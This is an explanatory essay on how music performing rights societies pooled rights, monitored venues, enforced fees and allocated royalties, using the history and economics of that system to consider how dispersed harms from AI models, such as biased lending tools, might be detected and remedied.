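# Collective monitoring of dispersed harms: performing rights societies and what they suggest for AI

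## Why dispersed harms go unnoticed and unpunished

In most countries a café, hotel or radio station that plays a song in public owes the songwriter a fee. The fee for one song in one café is tiny, and a popular song may play in thousands of places on the same night, nearly all of them where the songwriter can't hear it. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court said that users in the early American music trade were "so numerous and widespread", and most performances "so fleeting", that individual owners could not negotiate with users or detect those who failed to pay.

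A dispersed harm is spread so thinly, or is so hard to see from one position, that no single victim can detect, prove or pursue it. From 1851 songwriters dealt with this problem by forming performing rights societies, which license the public performance of their members' music, monitor its use, collect the fees and pay the members. The problem also arises well outside music. Smoke from a factory can do a little damage to each of a million people. A fault in an AI model can do something similar, because one model may answer millions of questions or take part in millions of decisions, while each person affected sees only their own.

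### Three kinds of dispersed harm

Victims of some harms notice that something went wrong but take it for a one-off. Suppose a shop's chatbot wrongly tells one customer in two hundred that the refund period has passed. Some complain and get an apology, others give up, and none has any reason to think that thousands of people were told the same thing.

Other harms are statistical. Suppose a bank screens loan applications with an AI tool that refuses 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 20% of other applicants with the same finances. A refusal looks ordinary to the person who gets it, since banks refuse many people for good reasons. Applicants would have to compare the two rates to detect the bias, and they don't have the figures. Even with the figures, a single applicant would struggle to prove that bias caused their refusal. Out of 1,000 applicants from the disadvantaged group, the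 tool refuses 300, of whom 200 would have been refused anyway. Nobody can tell which 100 were refused because of bias, so each refused applicant has a one-in-three chance of being a victim. A court that heard the claims one at a time and asked whether bias was more likely than not the cause would reject all 300.

The victim of a hidden harm sees no sign of it. For example, a landlord might ask a chatbot about a prospective tenant, be told falsely that the tenant has a fraud conviction, and choose someone else. The tenant would never learn of the exchange. Most of the songwriter's losses are hidden like this. A harm can also be hard to notice because it comes long after its cause. Daniel Solove, a scholar of privacy law, gives the example of a company that gathers data about a person when it should not. Ten years later, someone combines that data with other data, and the person is denied a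 loan as a result.

The remedy depends on the kind of harm. Comparing victims' reports can expose a harm that looks isolated. Reports do much less to expose a statistical harm, because the comparison also needs data on people whom the system treated well. A hidden harm produces no reports, so someone has to watch the place where it happens.

Researchers on AI risk describe much the same difficulties. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) reviewed 86 documents on large-scale risks to society and listed 50 sources of such risks. These include harm that appears subtly or over a long time, systems so complex that a causal link is hard to establish, and chains of companies in which responsibility is hard to assign. The review records what the literature contains without assessing how plausible each item is, so it is good evidence that the worry is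 common but doesn't show how much AI harm goes unseen.

### When a claim is worth bringing

A victim who does notice a harm still has to decide whether to act. Leaving aside anger and principle, a claim is worth bringing only if

chance of winning × award > cost of detection + cost of suit.

Suppose a café owes the songwriter $30 for playing a song, and the songwriter would win four such cases in five. The claim is then worth 0.8 × $30, or $24. If an evening spent listening in the café costs $50 and a suit costs $400, the songwriter would spend $450 to gain $24. The songwriter also does not know which cafés play the song. If one in five does, finding one takes five evenings on average, and the cost of a claim rises to $650.

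If 40 songwriters whose songs the café plays act together, one evening of listening picks up all 40 songs, and one suit covers them. The joint claim is worth $960 (40 × $24) and the cost is still $450, so the group gains $510. The claim covers the cost if it includes at least 19 songs. The group also wastes fewer evenings, since almost any café with music will be playing something by one of its members.

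Pooling has a limit, however, which matters a good deal later on. Some costs stay the same however many claims there are (the evening, the suit), and others come with each claim, such as proving who wrote a particular song. With *n* claims, the condition for each becomes

chance of winning × award > (fixed cost ÷ *n*) + cost per claim.

As *n* grows, each claim's share of the fixed cost shrinks towards zero, but the additional cost of handling each claim stays the same. If it cost $25 to prove the authorship of each song, claims worth $24 would lose money however many were pooled. Likewise, a million people harmed by the same fault in one AI model can share the cost of finding it, but they gain little from pooling their claims if each person needs an expert to reconstruct what happened to them.

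Legal scholars have reached similar conclusions about small claims in general. Weber and Faure (2015), in *Dispersed losses in tort law*, doubt that a rational victim of a small and widespread harm would sue alone. *The Class Action Rule* presents the class action as the answer, because a single suit on behalf of everyone affected spreads the costs over all the victims and so becomes viable. Each victim wins only a little, but the wrongdoer pays for the whole harm and loses the incentive to repeat it. A lone victim has no reason to consider this deterrent effect. A songwriter deciding whether to sue one café thinks about the $30 and gives little thought to the fees that a hundred other cafés might start paying other songwriters after hearing of the case.

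### Why large groups often fail to organise

Victims often do not band together, even when sharing costs would turn a loss into a surplus. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argues that in large groups "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" unless someone compels them or offers a separate reward. Each person can free ride, which means enjoying a benefit that others have paid for.

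Suppose every dollar spent on monitoring cafés recovers four dollars, and 1,000 songwriters share the proceeds equally whether or not they contributed. A songwriter who puts in $50 adds $200 to the proceeds and gets 20 cents back. All 1,000 would gain if everyone paid, but each does better by letting the others pay. Olson added that larger groups cost more to organise and are less likely to have a few members with enough at stake to pay for everybody. Olson called such groups "latent" and thought that only a selective incentive, meaning a reward or penalty that depends on whether a person contributes, would get them to act. The book's examples of large groups with urgent interests and little or no organisation were consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers.

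Free riding can stop victims from suing even when each claim is worth more than it costs to bring. In the abstract of *Deterrence and Aggregate Litigation*, the law professor Keith Hylton reports that, without class actions, the probability that any given victim brings such a claim falls towards zero as the number of victims rises.

Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, argue that Olson's claim about size holds when the cost of the shared benefit grows with the number of people who enjoy it, but fails when the cost is mostly fixed. A bridge, for example, costs the same however many people cross it, so a bigger group is more likely to include somebody willing and able to pay for it. If one person in a hundred would pay the whole cost, a group of 10 has about a 10% chance of including such a person, a group of 100 has roughly a 60% chance, and a group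 of 1,000 is almost certain to include one. A bigger group may also need fewer contributors. Raising $125 takes 25 people if each would give $5. If the average is still $5 but some people would give more, then under one plausible distribution the 20 most generous people in a group of 100 could raise it, as could the 16 most generous in a group of 10,000.

Olson knew of this possibility and dismissed it in a footnote as empirically trivial. Oliver and Marwell seem closer to the truth about monitoring, since the expensive parts (a network of listeners, a legal department, software that compares thousands of reports) cost much the same for 5,000 beneficiaries as for 50,000. The American case also fits their account. According to the Supreme Court, the composer Victor Herbert and "a handful of other composers" organised the country's first society, ASCAP, in 1914. But Oliver and Marwell concede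 that group size makes no difference when the cost is so high that nobody in the group can or will meet it. They see cost as the real obstacle to collective action, and a monitoring body can be expensive.

Music societies can pay royalties only to their members, which is a selective incentive of the kind Olson described, and victims of AI may have no equivalent. If a group of users presses a developer (a company that trains and offers AI models) into correcting a fault, everyone who uses the model gets the correction, including those who did nothing. People may still help when helping takes little effort. Oliver and Marwell point out that when the power fails in a street, many people assume a neighbour will ring the electricity company, yet someone nearly always does ring because a phone call is so easy. People might report AI harms too if reporting were as easy, and aggregated individual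 reporting, which means collecting such reports about one system and analysing them together, depends on their doing so. But they would first have to notice the harm, which may not be as obvious as a power cut.

### Why the threat of a lawsuit does little

Lawsuits are meant to deter harm as well as compensate for it, since a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared this deterrent with direct regulation and named four factors that decide between them: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm they do, whether they would face a suit at all, and what each system costs to run. The third factor weakens the case for relying on lawsuits to deter dispersed harms. Shavell observes in *A Model of the Socially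 Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) that a victim may not sue because the harm is "difficult to trace to its source" or "highly dispersed".

In the model, a company spends an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. But the company pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability *q*, and it can pay no more than its assets *y*. It therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), and behaves as though the harm were smaller than it is.

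Suppose a company with ample assets has a 30% chance of causing $1 million of harm, and a precaution costing $60,000 would cut that chance to 10%. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $200,000. But if victims sue only one time in twenty, it would reduce the company's expected liability by only $10,000, so the company skips it. The precaution would save the company money only if the chance of a suit were above 30%. A body that brings hidden harms to light could therefore change how companies behave without catching every one.

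Regulation requires companies to take care in advance, whether or not anyone would sue. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot tell how dangerous each company is, so it has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous. Combining regulation with liability usually works best, because liability pushes the riskier companies to do more than the standard requires. But when suits are rare enough, liability no longer has this effect. Shavell concluded that activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment call for substantial direct regulation.

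For dispersed harms, this conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the regulator knows how risks are distributed across companies. Shavell's regulator does not know the risk that each company poses, but uses that distribution to set the standard. Where nobody has recorded the harm, the regulator is unlikely to know even the distribution. The same lack of information keeps victims out of court, so somebody has to gather the evidence whichever tool a government prefers.

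### Five tasks for a collective body

Schovsbo (2010), in *The Necessity to collectivize copyright*, describes a collecting society as an organisation that licenses works, negotiates fees, monitors use, and collects and distributes the money on behalf of authors. Most of this applies to other dispersed harms if stated more generally, as five tasks. The table shows these tasks for the songwriter and for the bank's biased lending tool.

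| Task | Songs played in cafés | A biased lending tool |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain authority | Songwriters give the society the right to license their songs and to sue | Applicants agree to share their records and let the body act for them, or a law gives it the power |
| Detect | Find out which songs the cafés played | Gather enough decisions to compare refusal rates |
| Attribute | Match each song to its writer and each performance to a venue | Separate the tool's effect from applicants' finances and from decisions by bank staff |
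| Enforce | Charge the café, and sue if it refuses to pay | Get the bank or the developer to correct the tool and compensate applicants |
| Pay for itself | Keep part of the fees | Find a funder, or a share of any compensation |

As Schovsbo points out, authors who hand their rights to a society give up the power to refuse a particular use and accept payment instead. Songwriters were generally willing to do this because the power to refuse a café they would never hear of was worth very little to them. An applicant asked to hand over financial records has more to lose and may not be paid.

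The two columns differ most in the last row. A licensed café pays a fee every year, which funds the next year's monitoring, but a bank that corrects its lending tool owes nothing further. The more successful the body monitoring AI is, the less income it has.

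## How performing rights societies pooled rights and made enforcement pay

The first music society grew out of a lawsuit that the lyricist Ernest Bourget brought against two Paris cafés between 1847 and 1849. Bourget showed that a court would make a café pay enough to make suing worthwhile. Later societies added a shared catalogue, a single licence covering all of it, and investigators to catch unlicensed venues.

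### Bourget and the cafés

The societies tell the story as a dispute over a café bill. In *The History of Collective Management*, by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, Bourget hears his own compositions at the café Les Ambassadeurs and is angry that he has to pay for dinner while nobody pays him. In Sacem Luxembourg's *Our Mission*, he refuses to pay the bill. In *A Costly Glass of Water*, the economic historian Albinsson (2014) compared the legend with the handwritten verdicts and legal newspapers of the time and could not establish that the incident happened.

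The newspapers reported a different quarrel. On 7 May 1847 Bourget ordered a glass of sugar water at the Café Morel. The owner made too little on such drinks to serve them during the evening's music, so the staff turned Bourget away. The next day he wrote to forbid the café's singers to perform any of his songs. When he got no answer, he sued both Morel and Madame Varin, who ran Les Ambassadeurs. He asked the court either to ban the songs or to make the cafés pay ten francs for each performance, the rate that an older society of playwrights charged provincial theatres.

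Morel and Varin replied that the singers chose the songs, that they did not know whose songs these were, and that Bourget should welcome the publicity. The court forbade Morel to use the songs but acquitted Varin, because Bourget had written only to Morel. By the following summer Bourget's songs were back on both stages. A bailiff could not issue fines at that time of day, but somebody recorded three titles at Les Ambassadeurs on 7 June 1848 and four at the Café Morel on 12 June. The court then awarded Bourget 300 francs from each owner. Morel appealed and continued to have the songs performed in the meantime. In April 1849 he lost again and owed another 500 francs.

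Divided by the number of songs in the notes, the first awards come to 100 francs a song for Varin and 75 for Morel, when Bourget had asked for ten. The 500 francs equalled two years' wages for a carter. The sum was less alarming to a large café, since Albinsson gives weekday takings of 500 to 1,000 francs for such places a decade later. But it was far more than it cost to send someone to listen for an evening.

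Albinsson argues that these awards led authors to found a society because they could now expect the income to cover the cost of finding performances, bargaining with venues and policing them. The timing fits, but Albinsson infers this from the size of the awards, not from any record of the founders' reasoning. A court newspaper also reported that most comparable venues were already paying Bourget, so a well-known writer could evidently collect from willing venues on his own and needed the court for the two that refused. Albinsson suspects that Bourget went to the Café Morel to provoke a dispute.

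### SACEM and the right to sue

In March 1850 Bourget and the composers Victor Parizot and Paul Henrion opened a collecting agency with a publisher's help. The Société des Auteurs, Compositeurs et Éditeurs de Musique (SACEM) replaced it in February 1851. Publishers asked to join as soon as they heard of the plan. Many had bought the performing rights in the songs they printed but had given up on collecting, because they had no practical way of knowing who was singing which songs, or where. SACEM started with 43 members and had 350 a year later. It collected about 14,400 francs in its first full year, 115,000 francs ten years later and 4 million by 1910.

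French courts took decades to settle whether SACEM could sue for its members. A Paris commercial court ruled in 1866 that it could, but an appeal court disagreed. SACEM tried again in the name of its board of directors, and the appeal court accepted that in 1867. France's highest court recognised the society's standing in 1894, though lower courts were still arguing in 1903 about what kind of body it was. SACEM's takings grew anyway, which suggests that most venues paid without challenging its standing. A new monitoring body could not count on the companies it sues to do the same, and pooling claims achieves little if a court will not hear the group.

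### ASCAP's seven years without a payout

American composers had held a performing right since 1897 but had barely used it. Their publishers made their money from sheet music and treated performances as advertising, often paying singers to perform their songs. According to Jazz Age Lawyer's *100 Years of Whacking the Music Melon* (2021), a piece on a music-law history site, Broadway composers and publishers changed their minds when the new cabarets began using songs from current shows without permission. In February 1914 they launched the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), modeled on SACEM, with 91 songwriters as charter members.

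ASCAP's lawyer, Nathan Burkan, decided to charge only venue owners, not musicians, and wanted a fee too small to fight over. He predicted that "anyone" would pay it, according to Jazz Age Lawyer's *The Gospel of Performing Rights*. In autumn 1914, the trade paper Variety reported a scale of $15, $10 or $5 a month depending on size, and put the possible income at $12 million a year from 60,000 places (*60,000 Places Affected by "Cabaret Royalty"*). That estimate assumed an average of $200 a year per place, more than the top fee of $180.

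Few of the 60,000 paid. Four leading New York restaurants signed at once, telling Variety that they preferred a yearly fee to the risk of interference. According to EBSCO's *ASCAP Forms to Protect Writers and Publishers of Music*, ASCAP licensed 85 hotels and restaurants in the city in its first year. Others switched to old tunes or to free songs from two big publishers that had stayed out of ASCAP. Restaurant owners thought the idea of paying was backwards, since until then publishers had come to them asking for performances.

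The holdouts also argued that the Copyright Act of 1909 covered only public performance "for profit", and restaurants did not charge for the music. The composer Victor Herbert and the song's other copyright owners sued Shanley's, a Broadway restaurant whose singers had performed the title song of his comic opera *Sweethearts*, and lost in the lower courts. A music publisher lost a similar case against the company that ran the Vanderbilt Hotel. The hotel and restaurant lawyers pointed out that a guest paid the same for a meal with or without music and could not insist on hearing any, and one suggested that the song might have driven away more diners than it attracted.

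Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected these arguments in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Herbert v. Shanley Co* (1917). If only venues that charged admission had to pay, Holmes wrote, the right would be "very imperfectly protected". He reasoned that the public paid for the music in the price of the food, and that "If music did not pay it would be given up." It did not matter whether a particular song brought in customers, because the owner hired the band for profit. The ruling spared ASCAP from proving in each case that the music had earned the restaurant anything. Courts later applied it to cinemas and, most lucratively, to radio (Rosen, 2014, *Performing for profit*).

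Lawsuits meanwhile took part of the fees. An encyclopedia entry, *The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP)*, puts the society's legal costs for 1921–22 at over $40,000. Cinemas accounted for two-thirds of the roughly $380,000 that it billed in 1922. ASCAP made its first distribution in April 1921, after setting aside a reserve of $100,000. It shared $12,000 among 163 songwriters and gave the same amount to publishers. A committee of ten songwriters sorted their colleagues into four classes, largely by reputation and length of service. Irving Berlin, in the top class, got $166.82, and Ira Gershwin, in the bottom one, got $7.36.

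So for seven years the royalties that were supposed to attract members were only a promise. Many of the old-timers who had kept ASCAP going were rewarded in 1921, when the committee put them in the top class.

### From the member's rights to the venue's licence

A society starts by getting a grant of rights from each member, on terms that vary considerably. Britain's Performing Right Society (PRS), which publishers founded in 1914, did not at first insist on a full transfer. Bellido and Macmillan (2016), in *Music Copyright after Collectivisation*, found in its archives that in the 1920s it only recommended one, so that it could sue, and that it let one publisher hold back the works of Arthur Sullivan. Some large publishers still stayed out for years, and Novello joined only in 1936. In the United States, members of ASCAP and its rival Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI) keep the right to license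 their songs directly, as the antitrust settlements governing both societies require. Songwriters thus gave up less than they would have in a full transfer of ownership, which made it easier to join.

The larger a society's catalogue of members' songs, the more likely an inspector is to hear one of them during an evening at a venue. If the society represents half the songs that venues play, an inspector who hears ten songs has only about a one in a thousand chance (0.5 to the power of 10) of hearing none that belongs to a member. If it represents a fifth, an inspector who hears twenty songs still has only about a 1% chance of hearing none. These odds don't hold if a venue chooses its music to avoid the catalogue, as some New York restaurants did in 1914 and the American radio networks did for most of 1941. Avoiding the catalogue is hard to keep up when it holds most of the current hits, and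 ASCAP's members claimed 95% of them in 1914.

A blanket licence covers the whole catalogue for one fee, so a venue owes the same whether it plays ASCAP's songs five times a year or five thousand. Bourget's charge of ten francs a performance would have required counting every performance in every café. With a blanket licence, a society needs to find out only that a venue plays music and isn't on its list of licensees. To win in court, it must also prove that the venue played its members' songs, but a few songs are enough. The society still needs to know which songs venues played when it divides the money, which is a separate and harder job.

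Some courts have lightened the burden further. Le Droit d'Auteur (1951) reported a German case over unlicensed music in a hotel. The first court refused to accept prima facie proof (evidence that stands unless the other side rebuts it) in the society's favour, but a later ruling accepted it.

This works because a venue needs permission in advance. The society has to show that the venue lacked permission, but not how much a writer lost when a particular song was played. A company that uses an AI model needs no licence from the people its decisions affect, so a body acting for those people would usually have to prove that they were harmed, unless a law gave it something simpler to check.

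Fee formulas also rely on things an outsider can observe. ASCAP's first tariff charged cinemas ten cents per seat per year, or $50 for a cinema with 500 seats. In Britain today, the fee depends on how a business uses music and on its size, which may be measured by floor area or number of employees, according to PPL PRS's *Do I need TheMusicLicence?* PRS for Music's *Hotels, restaurants & cafés Tariff 'HR'* (2025) separates live from recorded music and has different rates for venues that spend more or less than £22,230 on live performers.

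Venues have a reason to reduce whatever the society uses to set its fees. PRS avoided billing musicians so as not to quarrel with them, but it unintentionally hurt them by at first charging venues according to the number of musicians in the orchestra. The musicians' union objected that managers were hiring fewer players to save on fees, and in 1919 it told its members to stop playing PRS music. PRS changed the formula to the number of seats.

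Under reciprocal agreements, each society licenses the other's catalogue in its own country and passes on the money. A café in London therefore needs no separate permission from songwriters in Paris or New York, and British inspectors enforce those songwriters' rights too. ASCAP had ties with societies in France, England, Germany and Italy in its first year. Critics in Britain called PRS's foreign alliances "un-English", but Bellido and Macmillan think the prospect of income from abroad helped persuade reluctant publishers to join.

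### Letters, investigators and a chicken restaurant

Societies rarely begin with a lawsuit. PRS found venues in the public registers of places that local councils had licensed for music, and wrote to them. It wrote to the committee of one church room in Bedfordshire eight times between 22 August and 31 December 1929. Where it could, it signed one agreement for a whole group, such as the Methodist Church or the guild of travelling showmen, which saved thousands of letters.

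If letters fail, the society sends someone to listen. A British hotelkeeper complained in a newspaper report held by Papers Past (1954) that a weekend guest had behaved "like a spy". The guest had listed every tune from the radio, the television and the band, and the hotelkeeper then received a demand for £47. American societies hire private investigators to do this too. *Music Public Performance Rights* (2020), a note by the law firm Dorsey, describes a case BMI won against a venue called Blue Moon over four songs. The venue had let its licence lapse and ignored several offers of a new one. BMI proved the performances with its investigator's sworn statement.

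ASCAP's dispute with Roscoe's House of Chicken and Waffles, a restaurant chain in southern California, shows each stage of enforcement. The facts come from Judge Paez's 2012 appeal court opinion in *Range Road Music v. East Coast Foods*. Roscoe's opened a branch with a jazz lounge in Long Beach in 2001. ASCAP offered it a licence soon afterwards and kept asking, without success, until 2007. In 2008 ASCAP hired Scott Greene to investigate. He had carried out more than 300 such investigations and considered himself knowledgeable about all music "except heavy metal and explicit rap".

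Greene visited on 30 May 2008 and secretly wrote down eight titles. Four were jazz pieces associated with John Coltrane, which the band played live and in several cases announced. The other four came from a CD by the group Hiroshima. Greene did not recognise those, so he went to the player and copied the titles from the case. ASCAP then confirmed that its members owned the copyrights, and the owners sued in their own names, with an ASCAP lawyer among their counsel.

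The court rejected the restaurant company's argument that only an expert could identify the songs, noting that millions of radio listeners do it every day. It also dismissed the company's claim that a different firm owned the branch, because the company's own name was on the liquor licence in the lounge window. The company had not contradicted Greene's evidence, so the copyright owners won without a trial.

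The claims in this case were easy to prove. For each additional song, Greene only had to write a line in a notebook and ASCAP only had to check the copyright. The work needed per claim limits what pooling can achieve, and here it was close to nothing. By contrast, an investigator who watched a bank's AI tool refuse eight loans would have learned very little about whether it was biased.

### Why venues pay

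The money came from statutory damages, which courts award for each infringed work without requiring proof of loss. The US Copyright Act ordinarily lets a court choose a figure between $750 and $30,000 per work. In the Roscoe's case, the court awarded $4,500 per song, or $36,000 for all eight. It also ordered the company and its president to pay $162,728.22 towards the owners' legal fees and costs, bringing the total to $198,728.22.

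Suppose a licence for such a lounge costs $1,500 a year. An owner who cares only about money will buy it if the yearly chance of a judgment, multiplied by what the venue would have to pay, is more than $1,500. The break-even chance is therefore $1,500 divided by that payment.

| What a losing venue pays | Amount | Yearly chance of a judgment above which a licence is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| One year's unpaid fee | $1,500 | 100% |
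| Seven years' unpaid fees | $10,500 | 14% |
| Statutory damages for eight songs | $36,000 | 4.2% |
| Damages plus the owners' legal fees and costs | $198,728 | 0.75% |

If courts awarded only the current year's license fee, a venue would never lose by waiting to be sued. Statutory damages are not tied to the harm and can exceed that fee, so a society can deter most venues while catching very few of them.

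The legal fees matter as much as the damages. Without the fee order, the owners would have spent at least $162,728 to win $36,000, so the award alone would not have justified suing. Paez blamed much of the expense on the company's efforts to obscure who owned the restaurant, so an ordinary case should cost less. But a society still badly needs its opponents to give in early. If 1,000 unlicensed venues each had a 4.2% chance of a judgment against them in a year, there would be about 42 judgments. Obtaining them would cost about $6.8 million at the Roscoe's rate, while licences for all 1,000 venues would bring in $1.5 million.

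In practice, most venues give in. Bellido and Macmillan found that PRS often received an offer to settle once it issued a writ, and that it used lawsuits to push whole industries, such as shipping, into general agreements. The showmen's guild renewed a deal that its own historian thought was bad, partly because PRS was known for rarely losing. Letters also help, because a venue that has received eight of them knows that the society has its address, and its chance of being sued is well above average.

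This power has drawbacks, since the award bears no relation to what the songwriters lost, and a small venue may pay because it can't afford to find out whether it has to. In 1938 a church official in Hove advised a colleague that it would be "safer for you to pay this tiresome tax". PRS sued a Dundee newspaper for calling its methods tyrannical. A monitoring body with similar powers would find that AI companies have far better lawyers than a parish hall, but a small firm that had only bought an AI tool might be in much the same position as the parish.

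### Paying informants

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association that software companies founded in 1988, pursues businesses that run unlicensed copies of its members' programs. Like a music society, it acts for many copyright owners at once and relies on the threat of statutory damages. A music society can send inspectors into a bar, but the Alliance can't walk into an office and look at the computers, so it depends heavily on tips, often from current or former employees. After a tip, its lawyers typically ask the business to audit its own computers and produce receipts for the software on them. The Alliance offers cash rewards for tips that lead to a settlement.

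An employee already knows what an investigator could not discover at a reasonable price, and the alliance pays no reward for a tip that leads nowhere. The audit also shifts much of the cost of proof to the business. Many AI harms resemble the software case more than the music case, because the evidence is in company records that few outsiders can see. Tips have their own bias, because they come from workplaces where somebody understands the rules and is willing to report a breach, perhaps after losing a job there. A firm whose staff are loyal or don't know the rules may never be reported.

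## How the societies find out what was played

PRS can't tell from a pub's blanket licence fee which songwriters earned it. To share out the money, PRS has to find out what the pub played or make a reasonable guess. Finding out exactly could cost more than the pub paid.

PRS for Music's *Distribution Policy*, as of April 2026, ranks three methods. The first choice is a census, in which PRS records and pays for every performance. If that is impractical, PRS records a representative sample of the performances and divides all the money accordingly. Failing that, it uses an analogy, dividing the money according to similar data, such as radio playlists in place of records of what pubs played.

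| Method | Share of broadcast revenue | Share of public performance revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Census | 90% | 30% |
| Sample | 9% | 9% |
| Analogy | 1% | 61% |

Public performance here covers concerts, pubs, shops, nightclubs and similar places. The two columns differ so much because large broadcasters pay high fees and log what they play, while most pubs pay little and keep no record.

### Counting every performance

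The BBC sends PRS an electronic log of the music on its radio stations. For many commercial stations, a company called Soundmouse identifies the songs automatically, and the stations themselves report the music in adverts and jingles. Television companies supply cue sheets, which list the pieces of music in each programme and how long each one lasts.

Software then compares each entry with PRS's database of registered works. It finds a match for about 90% of radio entries. Staff search for the rest by hand, but only if the uses of a work are worth at least £3. PRS keeps smaller amounts on file for three years in case they add up to £3. If they don't, it shares the money among the works it did identify, so a writer can receive nothing for a song even when the log is complete.

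The money from each station is divided among the songs it played, in proportion to their length and the likely size of the audience. On radio, a minute of music counts three times as much between 7 a.m. and noon, and twice as much in the afternoon, as it does late at night. In an example from PRS for Music, a station has £10,000 to distribute and plays 400 minutes at the lowest weight, 300 at double and 300 at triple. That makes 1,900 points, worth £5.26 each. A three-minute song would earn about £47 at 8 a.m. and £16 at midnight.

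For pop concerts, the record is the set list, which usually comes from the venue, the promoter or the artist's management. The fee is normally at least 4% of ticket sales, and PRS divides it among the songs played at that concert, with 80% for the headline act's songs and 20% for the support acts' songs. At 4%, the fee on £100,000 of ticket sales is £4,000, of which £3,200 is for the headliner's songs and £800 for the others, before PRS deducts its costs. With 16 headline songs and 8 support songs of equal length, each headline song would earn £200 and each support song £100.

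PRS accepts set lists for about three years, but a year after the licence period ends, it shares the fees from concerts without set lists among the songs on the set lists it has received. It pays any later claims out of other revenue. PRS classes this as a census, though it covers only the set lists that people sent in.

### What music users have to report

Most of these records come from the businesses that use the music. Article 17 of EU Directive 2014/26 requires member states to make users give a society the "relevant information at their disposal" that it needs to collect fees and pay rightholders, in a format and by a date that are agreed or set in advance. The duty covers only information that users already have and does not require them to start keeping records. A radio station can hand over its log, but a bar owner who plays CDs without listing them has nothing to report.

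The preamble to the EU directive lists auditing users and monitoring use among the tasks of rights management, so a society need not take users' reports on trust. A radio station has little reason to lie about which songs it played. A commercial station in Britain, for example, pays a percentage of its revenue whichever songs it logs. The fee for a classical concert, however, often depends on how much of the programme is PRS's repertoire, so PRS assesses each programme itself before it sends an invoice. An AI company asked to report harm done by its own model would have a stronger motive to leave things out than a concert promoter, because the report might lead to a lawsuit.

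Article 17 itself sets no penalty for failing to report. If a licensee sends no data, PRS for Music holds the money back, tries to get the records, and may eventually divide the money using data from somewhere similar. The licensee has already paid by then, so the songwriters whose music it played bear the loss from the missing report.

### How software recognises a recording

With audio fingerprinting, a society can identify recordings without asking the user. Wang (2003), in *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm*, described the method behind Shazam, a service that names a song from a few seconds of sound picked up by a phone. It works as follows:

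1. Turn the recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. Keep only the peaks, which are the points with more energy than everything around them. Noise hides some peaks and adds false ones, but the strongest usually survive.
2. Pair each peak with several others that come soon after it. Convert each pair into a number that encodes the two frequencies and the time between them. One peak could belong to almost any song, but a pair is about a million times more specific.
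3. Do this for every track in the catalogue, and store each number with the name of the track and the time at which the pair occurs.
4. Process the unknown clip in the same way and look up its numbers. For every match, subtract the time in the clip from the time in the track.
5. Look for a track where many matches give the same difference. If pairs at 2, 5 and 9 seconds into the clip match pairs at 62, 65 and 69 seconds into a track, the clip probably starts one minute into that track. Accidental matches with the wrong track give scattered differences.
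6. Accept the track only if enough matches line up. The operator sets this threshold according to how many false identifications it can tolerate, for example 0.1%.

The fifth step makes the method very resistant to noise. Wang reported that a 15-second clip can be identified when only 1–2% of its pairs survive. In a test with 10,000 tracks and noise recorded in a pub, the system recognised half of the 15-second clips when the noise was about eight times as powerful as the music. With 5-second clips, it reached the same rate only when the noise was no more than about twice as powerful.

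*Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* describes a system for monitoring broadcasts. Receivers in different places compute the fingerprints of local channels and send them to a central server, which compares them with its database and produces a playlist for each channel.

*Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024), a survey of the field, lists broadcast monitoring among the earliest uses of fingerprinting. Companies still rely on fingerprinting for this. López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring*, used fingerprints based on landmarks in the sound to search an archive covering more than 4,200 television channels. The music in the archive is often short, hidden behind speech and stored at low quality.

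Music in bars and nightclubs is harder still to identify. Araz, Cortès-Sebastià and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Neural Audio Fingerprint Robustness to Audio Degradation for Music Identification*, trained a neural network to produce the fingerprints and tested it on recordings from bars, nightclubs and concert halls. It identified 84.6% of ten-second clips, compared with 95.6% when the researchers added the noise artificially. The real figure may be lower than 84.6%, because the right answers came from another fingerprinting system, whose results people then checked, and the test would have left out any music that system failed to recognise. Nikou and Giannakopoulos (2025), in *Contrastive and Transfer Learning for Effective Audio Fingerprinting*, made phone recordings under heavy noise and detected only 56.5% of 15-second clips. But a device that listens all evening gets many attempts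 at each song, so it can miss some clips and still identify the song.

DJs also make tracks harder to identify when they speed them up, because this changes both the frequencies and the time between peaks. Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Neural Audio Fingerprinting using Music Foundation Models*, trained their system on stretched, pitch-shifted and compressed music to handle such changes. They got better results by starting from models already trained on music than by training from scratch.

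Fingerprinting finds only recordings that are already in the database. Anyone monitoring AI would face the same limit, since software can search for copies of a known harm but has nothing to compare a new one with. The method also recognises a particular recording, not the song, so Wang did not expect it to work on live music and thought the few artists it did match in concert were most likely lip-synching.

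### Sampling more where there is more money

PRS decides how many days of a station's output to process by comparing the revenue with the cost of handling the data. These are its minimum numbers of sample days per year:

| TV channel's annual revenue | Days | Radio station's annual revenue | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £15,000 | 4 | Under £5,000 | 0 (analogy) |
| £15,000–30,000 | 10 | £5,000–50,000 | 4 |
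| £30,000–60,000 | 37 | £50,000–100,000 | 8 |
| £60,000–100,000 | 91 | £100,000–200,000 | 16 |
| £100,000–200,000 | 181 | £200,000–500,000 | 32 |
| Over £200,000 | 365 | Over £750,000 | 365 |

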